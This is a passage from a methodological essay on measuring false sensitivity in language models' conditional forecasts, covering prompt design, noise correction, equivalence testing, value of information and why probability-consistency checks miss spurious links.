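Robinson tested whether the earlier answers caused the distortion by giving the models ten identical profiles, with the answers for the first nine people filled in, and having them generate only the tenth person's. In the health version, the answers were body mass index (BMI) and minutes spent sitting each day. One set of prompts paired high BMI with long sitting, while another used the same numbers but paired high BMI with short sitting. Across many repetitions, the correlation between Qwen's two new answers was 0.963 after the first arrangement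 and −0.670 after the second. For Llama, the correlations were 0.837 and −0.329. The correlations changed in the same direction for questions about trust in parliament and the courts.

Even one earlier set of answers can increase a model's error. When Robinson hid the answers of the one person who came before the target, Qwen's average error in the health correlations fell from 0.324 to 0.213. The case with one earlier person is the closest to asking for one branch and then the other. The experiments used survey answers, so the effect may differ in size for forecasts, but a test of false links should still avoid a procedure that can create them.

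Separate requests aren't better for every purpose. In Robinson's tests, hiding earlier answers made the spread of answers to individual questions less realistic. Robinson also cites two 2026 studies that disagree about whether to ask one simulated person survey questions together or separately. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) cites a test of 11 models in which requesting random numbers in batches gave different results from requesting them in separate calls.

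Experiments on people suggest another reason to keep the branches apart. In *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987) gave American students a short description of a man, told them he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and asked for the probability that he was an engineer. The average answer was 62%, but it was 73% among students who had just judged a different man from the same group, and 51% among those who had just judged the same man as a member of a group with 10 engineers. The students gave more weight to whichever information had changed, apparently because they took the change as a sign of what the task was about.

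A model that receives both Eurovision branches in one conversation could draw the same conclusion. FutureSearch's conditional tool, which forecasts both branches together, might produce a gap for this reason, or it might suppress one by keeping the two answers consistent. Someone evaluating that tool should test it as customers use it, but its gaps would not show how the underlying model answers each branch separately.

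### Supposition or news

The prompts ask the model to assume that a Nordic country wins. The tester could instead tell the model that one has won. In probability theory, supposing an event and learning only that it happened should lead to the same forecast, but people treat the two differently.

Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked 60 Princeton students about swing states in the 1992 American presidential election. One group saw whether Bill Clinton had won or lost one state, then estimated the probability of the same result in another. Their estimates averaged 64%. A second group, which only supposed the first result, averaged 53%, and a third, which was given no condition, averaged 51%. State results are linked, so some change was justified, but supposing a result barely changed the students' estimates.

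Jhang compared two ways of presenting information to language models, using 240 pairs of a situation and a statement about it. Each pair had one extra sentence that made the statement more likely and another that made it less likely. For example, if the ground is wet and people are holding umbrellas, news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain a less likely explanation. The model estimated the probability of the statement without the extra sentence and, in separate calls, with it. The prompt introduced the extra sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang ran 15 combinations of model and settings, some on only 120 of the pairs.

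With the "learned" wording, the average movement in the correct direction was between 16.1 and 28.9 points in all 15 combinations. The "someone said" wording reduced it by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of them. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, showed no clear reduction.

Giving hearsay less weight is reasonable, and nobody knows how far the models should have moved, because the material specifies only a direction. But hearsay also made some models move the wrong way more often. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of such moves rose from 7.9% to 12.5%, which giving hearsay less weight can't explain by itself.

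A wording that reduces the effect of every condition on the model's answers will make the model look better on control pairs without making it any better at recognising irrelevance. Testing linked pairs with the same wording reveals this, because their gaps shrink too.

Wording the condition as a supposition is the better default, since people usually request conditional forecasts that way. Wording it as news can also conflict with the date in the prompt. "A Nordic country has won the 2027 contest" implies that it is already May 2027, which contradicts the prompt's first line and makes the June meeting seem closer. Both branches have this problem, so the gap between them may still be valid, but a comparison with the question asked alone is not. The tester can run the news version on part of the set to see whether the result depends on the wording.

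The grammar of the supposition matters for linked pairs. *Four Approaches to Supposition*, by Eva, Shear and Fitelson, distinguishes indicative suppositions from subjunctive ones. "Assume that Mexico's central bank cuts its rate" is indicative, and the model should treat the cut as evidence about American interest rates and therefore about Brazil's. A reader could take the subjunctive version, "Suppose Mexico's central bank were to cut its rate", to mean that Mexico's rate changes while American rates stay as they are, which would justify almost no change in the forecast for Brazil. The tester should use the indicative throughout. "Assume that" also avoids "if", which matters because people judge "if" sentences partly by whether their parts seem relevant to each other (*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, 2026).

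### A bare number or reasoning first

Forecasting prompts differ in how much they ask the model to write. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes one prompt that asks for reasoning followed by a percentage and another that gives only "Forecast: 40%" as its example of a good answer.

Asking for a single probability can hide small reactions. In Jhang's experiment, the two small local models gave the same probability before and after 16% to 29% of the extra sentences, even though each sentence should have changed it. When Jhang asked for five estimates with weights and took their weighted average, unchanged answers almost disappeared, but OLMo-2-7B's estimate moved in the wrong direction about 40% of the time, up from about 16%. An identical 30% in both Eurovision branches may therefore mean only that the model tends to give round numbers.

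If the model writes out its reasoning, the tester can check whether it states that the contest has no bearing on interest rates or invents a connection. The explanation doesn't prove what produced the number, but it can show which invented connections recur.

There is little evidence on whether reasoning changes how far a forecast moves. Gemini 3.8 Flash's forecasts moved 1.7 points further on Jhang's relevant sentences at high reasoning effort than at low effort, while the effect of hearsay was the same at both. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, two older models, writing a few sentences of reasoning before the answer lowered the average probability by 2.4 and 1.8 points. A general shift like this is not a problem if all four prompts use the same format. But if the model gave the unconditional forecast as a bare number and reasoned in writing for the branches, the tester could mistake the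 shift for an effect of the condition.

A sensible plan is to run the whole test in the format that forecast users rely on, then repeat part of it in the other format. Many current models reason before giving even a bare number, so the tester should fix the reasoning effort setting and record it.

### Web search

Search should be off for the main test. If the contest has already taken place, the model may find the real winner, which will contradict one of the two branches. The model may then follow the assumption, follow the news or try to reconcile them, so its answer would no longer measure only the effect of the condition.

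Search causes problems for future conditions too. A model that has just read about a Nordic win may search for Nordic entries, while one given only the question searches for Brazilian inflation. Even when both search for news about Brazil, small differences in wording can bring up different articles. If one branch retrieves a pessimistic report on Brazilian growth, its probability of a rate cut will rise for a good reason unrelated to Eurovision.

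Telling a model not to search is not enough to ensure that it doesn't. Jhang ended every prompt with a request not to use tools and also checked the logs of the models that ran inside agent software. In trial runs of one such program, the models still reported a few available tools although the configuration listed none. In the main runs with that program, which covered 5,600 prompts, Jhang discarded 23 attempts, nearly all because the log contained a possible tool call.

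Some target questions can't be answered sensibly without recent news. For those, the tester can search once using the target question alone and paste the same article summaries into all four prompts. Testing a complete agent with live search is still worthwhile, because many people use one. For that test, the tester should send all four prompts on the same day and save the articles from each run. If the articles from two runs of the same prompt differ as much as the articles from the two branches, the condition probably didn't cause the difference between the branches.

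### A condition drawn at random

A sceptic could call the test unfair because people in ordinary conversation expect a speaker to mention only what is relevant. The philosopher Paul Grice described this expectation as part of a "cooperative principle". Someone who brings up Eurovision when asking about Brazilian interest rates implies that the contest matters. A model that learned from human writing may respond to that implication, as a polite listener would.

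Schwarz and colleagues found that people do respond to it. In another of their experiments, 44 German students read about Hans K., a careful man who enjoyed mathematical puzzles, and estimated the probability that he was one of the 30 engineers in a group of 100. Students who believed a psychologist had written the description answered 76% on average, while those who believed a computer had drawn the same sentences at random from psychologists' files answered 40%.

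Later evidence for the conversational explanation is mixed. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, Igou and Bless (2005) report that useless information about a product weakened the influence of useful information, but not when they gave participants reason to doubt that the normal rules of conversation applied. Kemmelmeier (2007) reanalysed their data in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* and found at most weak support for the explanation.

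The objection applies less to the branch gap than to the shift from the unconditional forecast, because both branches imply equally that Eurovision matters and neither suggests a direction. To answer 38% in one and 27% in the other, the model has to come up with its own reason why a Nordic win would make a rate cut more likely. The implied relevance may still prompt it to do so.

The tester can check this by putting one of two sentences before the assumption: "A program drew the following assumption at random from a long list" or "An analyst picked the following assumption by hand from a long list." The sentences are equally long, so the comparison isolates how the assumption was chosen. Neither should describe the assumption as irrelevant, because that would give away the answer. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses a related design, in which an obviously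 random fact, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", comes before a question about the weight of a pelican. The test described here instead keeps the same serious assumption in both versions and changes only how it is said to have been selected.

Suppose the gap is 11 points when an analyst picks the condition and 2 points when a program draws it (both numbers are invented). Most of the gap would then come from the implication that the condition is relevant, and the model could largely ignore the condition without it. This fault would be fairly mild for a person who chooses each condition with care. It would be more serious in software that tries hundreds of conditions in search of cruxes, because every prompt would imply a relevance that nobody had judged. If the gap stays near 11 points in both versions, implied relevance is probably not the main cause.

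The phrase "at random" may also imply that a sample is representative. When Schwarz and colleagues presented the Hans K. task as a problem for statisticians, the average answer was 74% for the randomly drawn description and 55% for the one written by a researcher. The difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level, but the researchers suggest that students understood the phrase this way. A forecasting prompt may invite the same reading, so the random version could produce the larger gap.

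The tester should add the same sentences to the linked pairs. A Mexican rate cut is evidence about Brazil whether an analyst or a program selected it, so the gap should be the same in both versions. If the gap nearly disappears when a program selects the condition, the model is treating "at random" as an instruction to ignore whatever follows. A small gap on the Eurovision pair then doesn't show that the model can recognise an irrelevant condition.

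## How is false sensitivity calculated?

In the invented Eurovision example, the branch gap is 0.38 − 0.27 = 0.11. Some of that gap may come from the condition and some from random variation between answers. To measure false sensitivity, the tester must estimate the random part, subtract it, and combine what remains across many control pairs.

### Points or log-odds

The tester can also express the gap in odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 0.38 is odds of 0.613 and 0.27 is odds of 0.370. Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an event by a factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the event happens divided by its probability if the event doesn't happen. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting agent that uses this rule. It starts from a base probability and multiplies the odds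 by one factor for each piece of evidence, with a factor of 1 for neutral evidence.

An irrelevant condition should have a factor of 1 whether or not it happens, so the odds should be the same in both branches. In the Eurovision example, they are 1.66 times as high if a Nordic country wins. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the log-odds gap:

log-odds gap = ln[P(A|B) / (1 − P(A|B))] − ln[P(A|not B) / (1 − P(A|not B))]

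Here it is 0.51. Like the branch gap, it is zero for independent events.

Log-odds are better than percentage points for comparing questions with different base rates. Suppose a model multiplies the odds by 1.66 whenever it reads about a Nordic win. A forecast of 5% then rises to 8%, and a forecast of 50% rises to 62%. The log-odds gap is the same for both questions, but the branch gap is 3 points for the first and 12 for the second. A tester who looked only at points would wrongly conclude that the model is steadier on unlikely events.

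Log-odds exaggerate small differences near 0 and 1. The difference between answers of 1% and 2% is 0.70 in log-odds, more than in the Eurovision example, and it may be due to rounding. An answer of 0% has no finite log-odds. Points are also in the same units as the tolerance. If the target questions have probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, the branch gap in points should be the main result. The log-odds gap can then help check whether a difference between two groups of questions is due only to their base rates. The tester should average the runs in each branch before converting them to log-odds, so that a single answer of 0% doesn't make the gap infinite.

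### How far apart are two answers to the same prompt?

The average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, is a misleading summary of a test because random differences don't cancel out.

Suppose a model's answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.05, or 5 points. The difference between two answers has a standard deviation of √2 × σ = 0.071, and its average size is 2σ/√π = 0.056. A model with no false sensitivity would therefore have an average gap of 5.6 points with one run per branch. A noisier model would have a larger average gap even if it treated the questions as unrelated.

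Five points is a realistic value for σ. If the noise is roughly normal, the differences Jhang found between repeated answers correspond to standard deviations of about 2.0 points for gpt-6.1-sol and 8.5 for Qwen3-8B.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured the noise floor of a complete forecasting system by running it twice on the same questions with different random seeds. This was a control for an experiment with planted news articles. The system used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write search queries, rate and summarise the articles it retrieved, and produce five forecasts, of which it reported the median. The two reported forecasts differed by 0.06 on average, and for 12% of questions they fell on opposite sides of 0.5. A tester who counted such crossings as responses to a condition would have recorded them even though no condition had changed. Taking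 the median probably removed some noise, so single forecasts would vary more.

Lu and Zhang also ran a placebo test, adding five balanced articles about each question's topic. These articles raised the average forecast by 3.6 points, and Lu and Zhang subtracted this increase from the effect of the planted articles. Both the branch gap and a shift from the unconditional forecast need a correction for noise, but only the shift also needs the placebo effect subtracted.

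### Subtracting the noise

Squared gaps are easier to correct than absolute ones. Let *d* be the gap that would remain for a pair after an unlimited number of runs, and let *g* be the gap between the branch averages after *k* runs per branch. Each average has a random error with variance σ²/*k*, and the errors are independent, so their difference has variance 2σ²/*k*. The expected value of *g*² is therefore *d*² + 2σ²/*k*, which gives the correction:

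mean of *d*² ≈ mean of *g*² − 2σ²/*k*

Suppose the mean squared gap over a set of control pairs is 0.0081, with one run per branch and σ = 0.05. The square root is 0.09, so the typical gap before correcting for noise is 9 points. The noise term is 2 × 0.0025 / 1 = 0.005. Subtracting it leaves 0.0031, whose square root is about 0.056, so the typical false gap is about 5.6 points. Two identical prompts also differ by 0.056 on average, but this is a coincidence. With ten runs per branch, the noise term would be 0.0005.

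A model's answers usually vary more on some questions than on others. With at least two runs per branch, the tester can calculate the sample variance of the answers in each branch, add the two variances, divide by *k* and subtract the result from that pair's squared gap. With one run per branch, the tester has to estimate σ from a separate set of repeated prompts. The difference can be negative by chance. The tester should keep negative values when averaging over pairs, because replacing them with zero would make every model look more sensitive than it is.

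Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, use a similar method. They asked six small open models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, given a short description. In a new conversation, they repeated the description and added a decision with costs for each kind of mistake. The costs had no bearing on the probability, so it should have stayed the same. The original probability was an average of five answers and the later one a single answer, so the average difference due to noise alone is:

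noise floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

Here σ_C is the standard deviation of a single answer with the decision, and σ_A is the standard deviation of one without it. To calculate the change beyond noise, Yamin and colleagues square the average absolute change, subtract the square of the noise floor and take the square root of the result. The change beyond noise was between 0.16 and 0.24 when the models gave only a probability and an action, without reasoning first.

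Yamin and colleagues call their floor "a reference, not a correction" and say that subtracting it can't recover the true change. One difficulty is that they start from absolute changes. In an invented example, a model has a false gap of 20 points on one pair in ten and none on the others, with σ = 0.05 and one run per branch. Applying their subtraction to the average absolute gap gives 4.3 points, which matches neither the true average (2 points) nor the true root mean square (6.3 points). Subtracting 2σ²/*k* from the mean squared gap and taking the square root recovers the 6.3, apart from sampling error.

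The correction for squares also doesn't require normally distributed noise, which matters because models tend to answer in round numbers. Yamin and colleagues report that about half of the models' repeated answers were identical when the models did not reason first. This makes the researchers' conversion from σ to an average difference approximate.

A model's temperature controls the randomness of its output. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting it to zero to remove the noise, unless the study is about the model's behaviour at that temperature. In one of the paper's examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1 and the variance between questions triples.

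Setting the temperature to zero can exaggerate the gap between two branches. Suppose a model answers either 30% or 40%, giving 30% slightly more often in one branch and 40% slightly more often in the other. The average forecasts barely differ, but at temperature zero the gap would be 10 points. Many commercial models also don't let users control the temperature. The tester needs a different random seed for each run, because reusing one seed can produce identical answers and a false noise estimate of zero.

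### One pair with one run or ten

The standard error of a branch gap (the typical size of its random error) is σ × √(2/*k*). With σ = 0.05 and one run per branch (*k* = 1), it is 0.071, so the Eurovision gap of 0.11 is 1.6 standard errors from zero. Two identical prompts would differ by at least that much about 12% of the time. With ten runs per branch, the standard error falls to 0.022. A gap of 0.11 is then 4.9 standard errors from zero, and noise would produce one at least that large about once in a million tests. The gap also exceeds a tolerance of 0.02 by 4.0 standard errors.

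Ten runs would therefore be enough to show a false link between these two questions, if the tester chose the pair in advance. Among 100 control pairs with one run per branch, noise alone would produce about 12 gaps of 11 points or more, so picking out the largest gap would not show a false link.

Running the model more times on the same pairs doesn't show how it would behave on other pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from generating a new answer to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over runs reduces only prediction noise. When Wang compared models on standard tests, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so averaging made the comparisons much more precise. Whether averaging helps as much with branch gaps depends on how much the false gaps differ between pairs,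 which the tester can estimate with the correction above.

Pairing the two branches of each target question also removes the large variation between questions. Suppose the probabilities of 100 target questions are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. If the tester used one set of 100 questions for B and a different set for not B, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, even if B had no effect on the model's answers. Asking both branches of the same 100 questions reduces the standard error to 0.7 points. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest significant difference between two typical models from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

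### Combining the pairs

Noise tends to cancel out in the average signed gap, unlike in the average absolute gap, but so do real reactions in opposite directions. If a model raises one forecast by 11 points and lowers another by 11, its average signed gap is zero even though it has drawn two false links.

The sign also depends on which outcome the tester calls B. If B were "no Nordic country wins", the Eurovision gap would be −11 points. A signed average therefore needs a consistent rule, such as always using B for the branch in which the event happens. It can then detect a shared tendency, for instance if the model raises its forecasts whenever it reads that something has happened. A test also needs the corrected mean squared gap, which measures the size of the reactions in either direction.

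Averaging over different types of pair can hide a fault in a similar way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) studied whether training a model on bad medical advice changes its behaviour on other subjects. In a preliminary run with seven types of question, the overall score did not move, although two of the types showed clear shifts. The tester should therefore report lottery draws, pairs from different fields and pairs from the same field separately.

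The calculation must also group results by target question. If a tester pairs each of 10 target questions with 10 conditions, the 100 resulting gaps are not independent, because a model that raises its forecast of a Brazilian rate cut after one piece of cheerful news may also raise it after others. If gaps for the same target question have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 1.9 times as large as it would be for independent gaps, and the 100 pairs provide only about as much information as 27 independent pairs.

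Miller found a larger effect on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, where grouping the questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error. Repeated runs of the same pair also need to be grouped. Ten runs on each of 100 pairs give 100 average gaps, and treating the runs as 1,000 independent results would make the test look far more precise than it is.

Resampling is a simple way to account for the grouping. The tester draws target questions at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set, and includes all of a question's pairs each time it is drawn. The tester recalculates the result for thousands of such samples and uses the spread of the results to set the interval. Kaplan did this 10,000 times, keeping the paraphrases of each question together. If the same condition appears with several target questions, the gaps that share it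 are also linked, so it is easier to use each condition only once.

### How many pairs does a test need?

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. It also works for two branches:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + 2σ²/*k*) / δ²

Here *n* is the number of independent pairs, δ is the average signed gap the tester wants to detect, and τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps across pairs. The variance of the measured gaps is τ² + 2σ²/*k*. The 1.96 comes from allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ.

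If the measured gaps have a standard deviation of 7 points, detecting an average signed gap of 2 points takes about 2.8² × 7² / 2² = 96 pairs. Noise alone produces a standard deviation of about 7 points when σ is 5 points and each branch is run once. With 24 pairs, the test could reliably detect only an average signed gap of 4 points or more.

The test needs more pairs if the false gap varies from pair to pair. With a standard deviation of 5.6 points across pairs, it needs 159 pairs with one run per branch, or 71 with ten. Even with unlimited runs it would need 61, because averaging over runs doesn't reduce the variation between pairs. The 159 pairs require 318 answers and the 71 pairs require 1,420, so adding pairs is the more efficient way to measure the signed average, unless most of the work is checking pairs by hand.

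### Showing that a gap is small enough

A test may fail to find a gap because the model has none, or because there were too few pairs to detect one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes confusing these two cases as one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. It recommends equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter.

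The researcher first sets a lower and an upper bound for effects that are too small to matter. One test then checks whether the effect is significantly below the upper bound, and another whether it is significantly above the lower bound. If both results are significant at the 5% level, the effect is considered practically equivalent to zero. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely inside the bounds. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) bases the bounds on the smallest effect of interest. For control pairs, the tolerance sets the bounds. Even lottery draws, whose correct gap is exactly zero, need bounds because no finite test can prove that a gap is exactly zero.

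Suppose the tolerance is 2 points and the measured gaps have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 7. These invented results show how the conclusion depends on the number of pairs:

| Pairs | 90% interval for the average signed gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −1.7 to 2.7 points | Inconclusive |
| 96 | −0.7 to 1.7 points | Within the tolerance |
| 1,000 | 0.1 to 0.9 points | Above zero, but within the tolerance |

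An ordinary significance test would find no gap in the first two cases. With 1,000 pairs, it would find a gap too small to matter. If the true average is exactly zero, about 105 pairs give an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. When nobody has set bounds in advance, the tester can follow Kaplan and report the narrowest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, which is ±1.7 points for the 96 pairs.

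This test checks only whether the average signed gap is small, so a model can pass it with large reactions in opposite directions that cancel out. The tester should therefore also check the size of the reactions. With a 2-point tolerance, the upper 95% limit of the corrected mean squared gap should be below 0.02² = 0.0004.

For this check, extra runs help more than extra pairs. If σ is 5 points and the model has no false gaps, an 80% chance of passing takes roughly 1,900 pairs with one run per branch, but about 20 pairs with ten runs per branch. This is because ten times as many runs makes the noise in the squared gaps ten times smaller, while ten times as many pairs makes it only about three times smaller. Twenty pairs would be a poor sample of questions, so about 100 target questions with ten runs per branch is a reasonable compromise.

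### False value of information

People who use conditional forecasts to choose research questions rarely look at the gap itself. They want the value of information, which is how much uncertainty about the target question they can expect to remove by learning the answer to the condition. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure uncertainty by entropy. For a probability *x*, the entropy in bits is:

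H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*)

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when *x* is 0.5, and it is zero when the outcome is certain. If *p* is the forecast before the answer is known, *q* is the probability of B, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the forecasts given B and not B, then:

value of information = H(*p*) − *q*H(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*)H(*p*₀)

In the Eurovision example, *q* is 0.27, *p*₁ is 0.38 and *p*₀ is 0.27. The weighted average of the two conditional forecasts is 0.27 × 0.38 + 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.30, which matches the unconditional forecast. The entropy is 0.881 bits before the contest. It would be 0.958 bits after a Nordic win and 0.841 bits otherwise, a weighted average of 0.873. The calculated value of information is therefore about 0.008 bits, while the true value is zero.

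Real cruxes also remove little uncertainty, so a false value of 0.008 bits could plausibly rank the Eurovision question above some useful ones. In Dai and colleagues' benchmark, which grades proposed cruxes by movements in market prices, the best model averaged 0.016 bits, though that figure comes from a different kind of forecast.

The tester should calculate *p* as the weighted average of the forecasts in the two branches instead of using the separate unconditional forecast. For the model that answers 30% to the question alone and 36% in both branches, using 30% for *p* gives a value of −0.061 bits, which is impossible for a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent. The weighted average is 36%, which gives a value of zero. The jump from 30% to 36% is still a fault, but the tester should count it in the comparison with the placebo.

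Noise also inflates the measured value of information. For small gaps, this value is approximately *q*(1 − *q*) × *g*² / (2 ln 2 × *p*(1 − *p*)), where *g* is the branch gap. Because the gap is squared, random differences in either direction increase the value. With the probabilities in the Eurovision example, σ = 0.05 and one run per branch (*k* = 1), noise alone adds an average of 0.003 bits. Ten runs per branch reduce that to 0.0003, and subtracting 2σ²/*k* from *g*² removes most of the rest. If a program ranks hundreds of possible cruxes after one run each, the highest-ranked will tend to be those that noise inflated most.

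### The model that never updates

A program that answers 30% to every prompt would score perfectly on all these measures, because its branch gaps, noise and false value of information would all be zero. But it would be useless for conditional forecasts, because it would still answer 30% after a Mexican rate cut. A language model that ignores every condition would score equally well once the tester had removed its noise.

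The tester therefore has to report the score on control pairs next to the response on linked pairs. For linked pairs, the tester measures the gap in the direction the known link implies, so a reaction in the wrong direction counts against the model. A larger response isn't always better, so when logic determines the correct forecast, the tester can also measure how far the model's forecast is from it.

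One useful summary is the chance that a randomly chosen linked pair has a larger absolute gap than a randomly chosen control pair, with ties counting as half. A model that never updates scores 50%, and a model whose gaps on linked pairs are all larger than its gaps on control pairs scores 100%. Halving every reaction leaves the score unchanged, apart from noise, so a prompt can't improve it just by making the model react less to relevant and irrelevant conditions alike. The score ignores the direction and absolute size of the gaps, so it should accompany the separate results for linked and control pairs.

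### A specimen table of results

The results below are invented and assume 100 target questions, each with one condition of every type, ten runs per branch and σ = 5 points. The top row is a null test like the one Kaplan used, which compares two sets of answers from an unchanged model. Here the tester runs the same branch in two separate sets of ten and treats the difference between them as a gap. If this row were clearly different from zero, something would be wrong with the procedure.

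All gaps are in points. Gap size is the root mean square gap, given before and after the noise correction. The last column counts pairs with a gap of more than 6.4 points in either direction. This threshold is the 2-point tolerance plus 1.96 standard errors.

| Type of pair | Average signed gap (90% interval) | Size before correction | Size after correction | Pairs clearly beyond tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
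| Null test | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.5) | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0 of 100 |
| Independent by construction | 0.2 (−0.2 to 0.6) | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1 of 100 |
| Different fields | 0.6 (−0.4 to 1.6) | 6.0 | 5.6 | 27 of 100 |
| Same field, no link | 1.9 (0.6 to 3.2) | 8.0 | 7.7 | 41 of 100 |
| Linked, in the expected direction | 8.5 (7.3 to 9.7) | 11.0 | 10.8 | 63 of 100 |

This model correctly ignores lottery draws. On pairs from different fields, its average signed gap is within the tolerance because large reactions in opposite directions cancel, but the typical gap is 5.6 points. On unlinked pairs from the same field, the gaps are larger and the average is no longer safely within the tolerance. The model responds to real links, but its reactions to some irrelevant conditions are just as large, so a single gap of 8 points gives a user little reason to believe that the two questions are connected.

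## Why do consistency checks miss the fault?

A consistency check tests whether a model's probabilities jointly obey the rules of probability. Like a control pair, it needs no outcomes, so researchers can use it on questions that won't resolve for years. But a model can pass every such check and still have a large false branch gap, because a false link doesn't have to break any of those rules.

### Betting against a contradiction

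Researchers often measure a contradiction by imagining a bettor who can trade at the model's probabilities as prices. If the probabilities contradict one another, some combination of bets, known as a Dutch book, makes money whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar build on the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a Dutch book exists if and only if no probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities.

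One rule of probability is that P(A) × P(B|A) = P(A and B). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a 30% chance of a Brazilian rate cut, a 40% chance of a Nordic win given a cut, and a 20% chance of both. The first two numbers imply a 12% chance of both, so the model contradicts itself. The bettor makes three trades in contracts that pay $100:

| Trade | Cut and Nordic win | Cut, no Nordic win | No cut |
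|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a contract on a Nordic win for $40, with a refund if there is no cut | +$60 | −$40 | $0 |
| Buy 0.4 of a contract on a cut for $12 | +$28 | +$28 | −$12 |
| Sell a contract on both events for $20 | −$80 | +$20 | +$20 |
| Total | +$8 | +$8 | +$8 |

Together, the two purchases amount to buying a contract on both events for $12. The bettor sells that contract for $20 and keeps the $8 difference.

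If prices were fixed, the bettor could repeat these trades forever, so a useful measure has to limit the profit. Paleka and colleagues let the prices move as the bettor trades and record the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. Their formula gives 0.012 for this example, and they count 0.01 or more as a failure. A model would score about 0.01 if it gave one party in a two-party election a 50% chance of winning and the other 60%.

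### Do consistent models forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues tested language models against ten rules. The simplest are that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and that two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. Others cover "and", "or" and conditional probabilities. They used 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, all date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

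For each rule, Paleka and colleagues compared the size of each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score. The correlation for the rule in the betting example was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. Only the 0.92 exceeds 0.9 among the 40 correlations, which cover ten rules, two sets of questions and two measures of contradiction. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlation on the profit measure was 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions. The comparison included only about a dozen forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both forecasting and avoiding contradictions.

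The rule that applies to the Eurovision forecasts is the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + (1 − P(B)) × P(A|not B)

On the profit measure, violations of this rule had almost no relation to accuracy, with correlations of 0.20 and −0.11. On the other measure, which is based on a statistical test, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.06.

Andrews and Sarkar checked all the rules at once on a narrower subject. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. They asked for the probability of each range and each combination of ranges, 14 events in all, each in a separate session. They then used a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under fixed limits, to calculate the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. This profit also equals the smallest *x* for which changing each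 probability by at most *x* could make the whole set consistent.

Over 100 combinations of stock and day, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the answers consistent would therefore require changes of up to 0.2 percentage points for the first model and 20 for the second. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but more consistent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Adding questions about how two stocks would both move on the same day made its answers less consistent, raising the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than its entire profit in the basic test.

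Andrews and Sarkar also added notes that should not affect a forecast, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the seven notes made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent. But the guaranteed profit doesn't measure how far a note moves the forecasts. If a note raised the probability of a gain from 50% to 60% and lowered the probability of a loss from 50% to 40%, the profit would remain zero. Andrews and Sarkar similarly note that a consistent forecaster can be inaccurate, since one who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

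### A false link can be consistent

In the invented Eurovision example, the model gives a 30% chance of a rate cut, 38% if a Nordic country wins and 27% if none does. These forecasts fit together exactly if the model puts the chance of a Nordic win at 3/11, or about 27%:

3/11 × 0.38 + 8/11 × 0.27 = 0.30

The proof that no bettor can guarantee a profit uses an imaginary box of 1,100 tickets, each with one outcome for the rate decision and one for the contest. The table shows one box that matches the model's forecasts and another in which the two events are unrelated.

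| Outcome | Tickets in the model's box | Tickets in the unrelated box |
|---|---|---|
| Cut, Nordic win | 114 | 90 |
| No cut, Nordic win | 186 | 210 |
| Cut, no Nordic win | 216 | 240 |
| No cut, no Nordic win | 584 | 560 |

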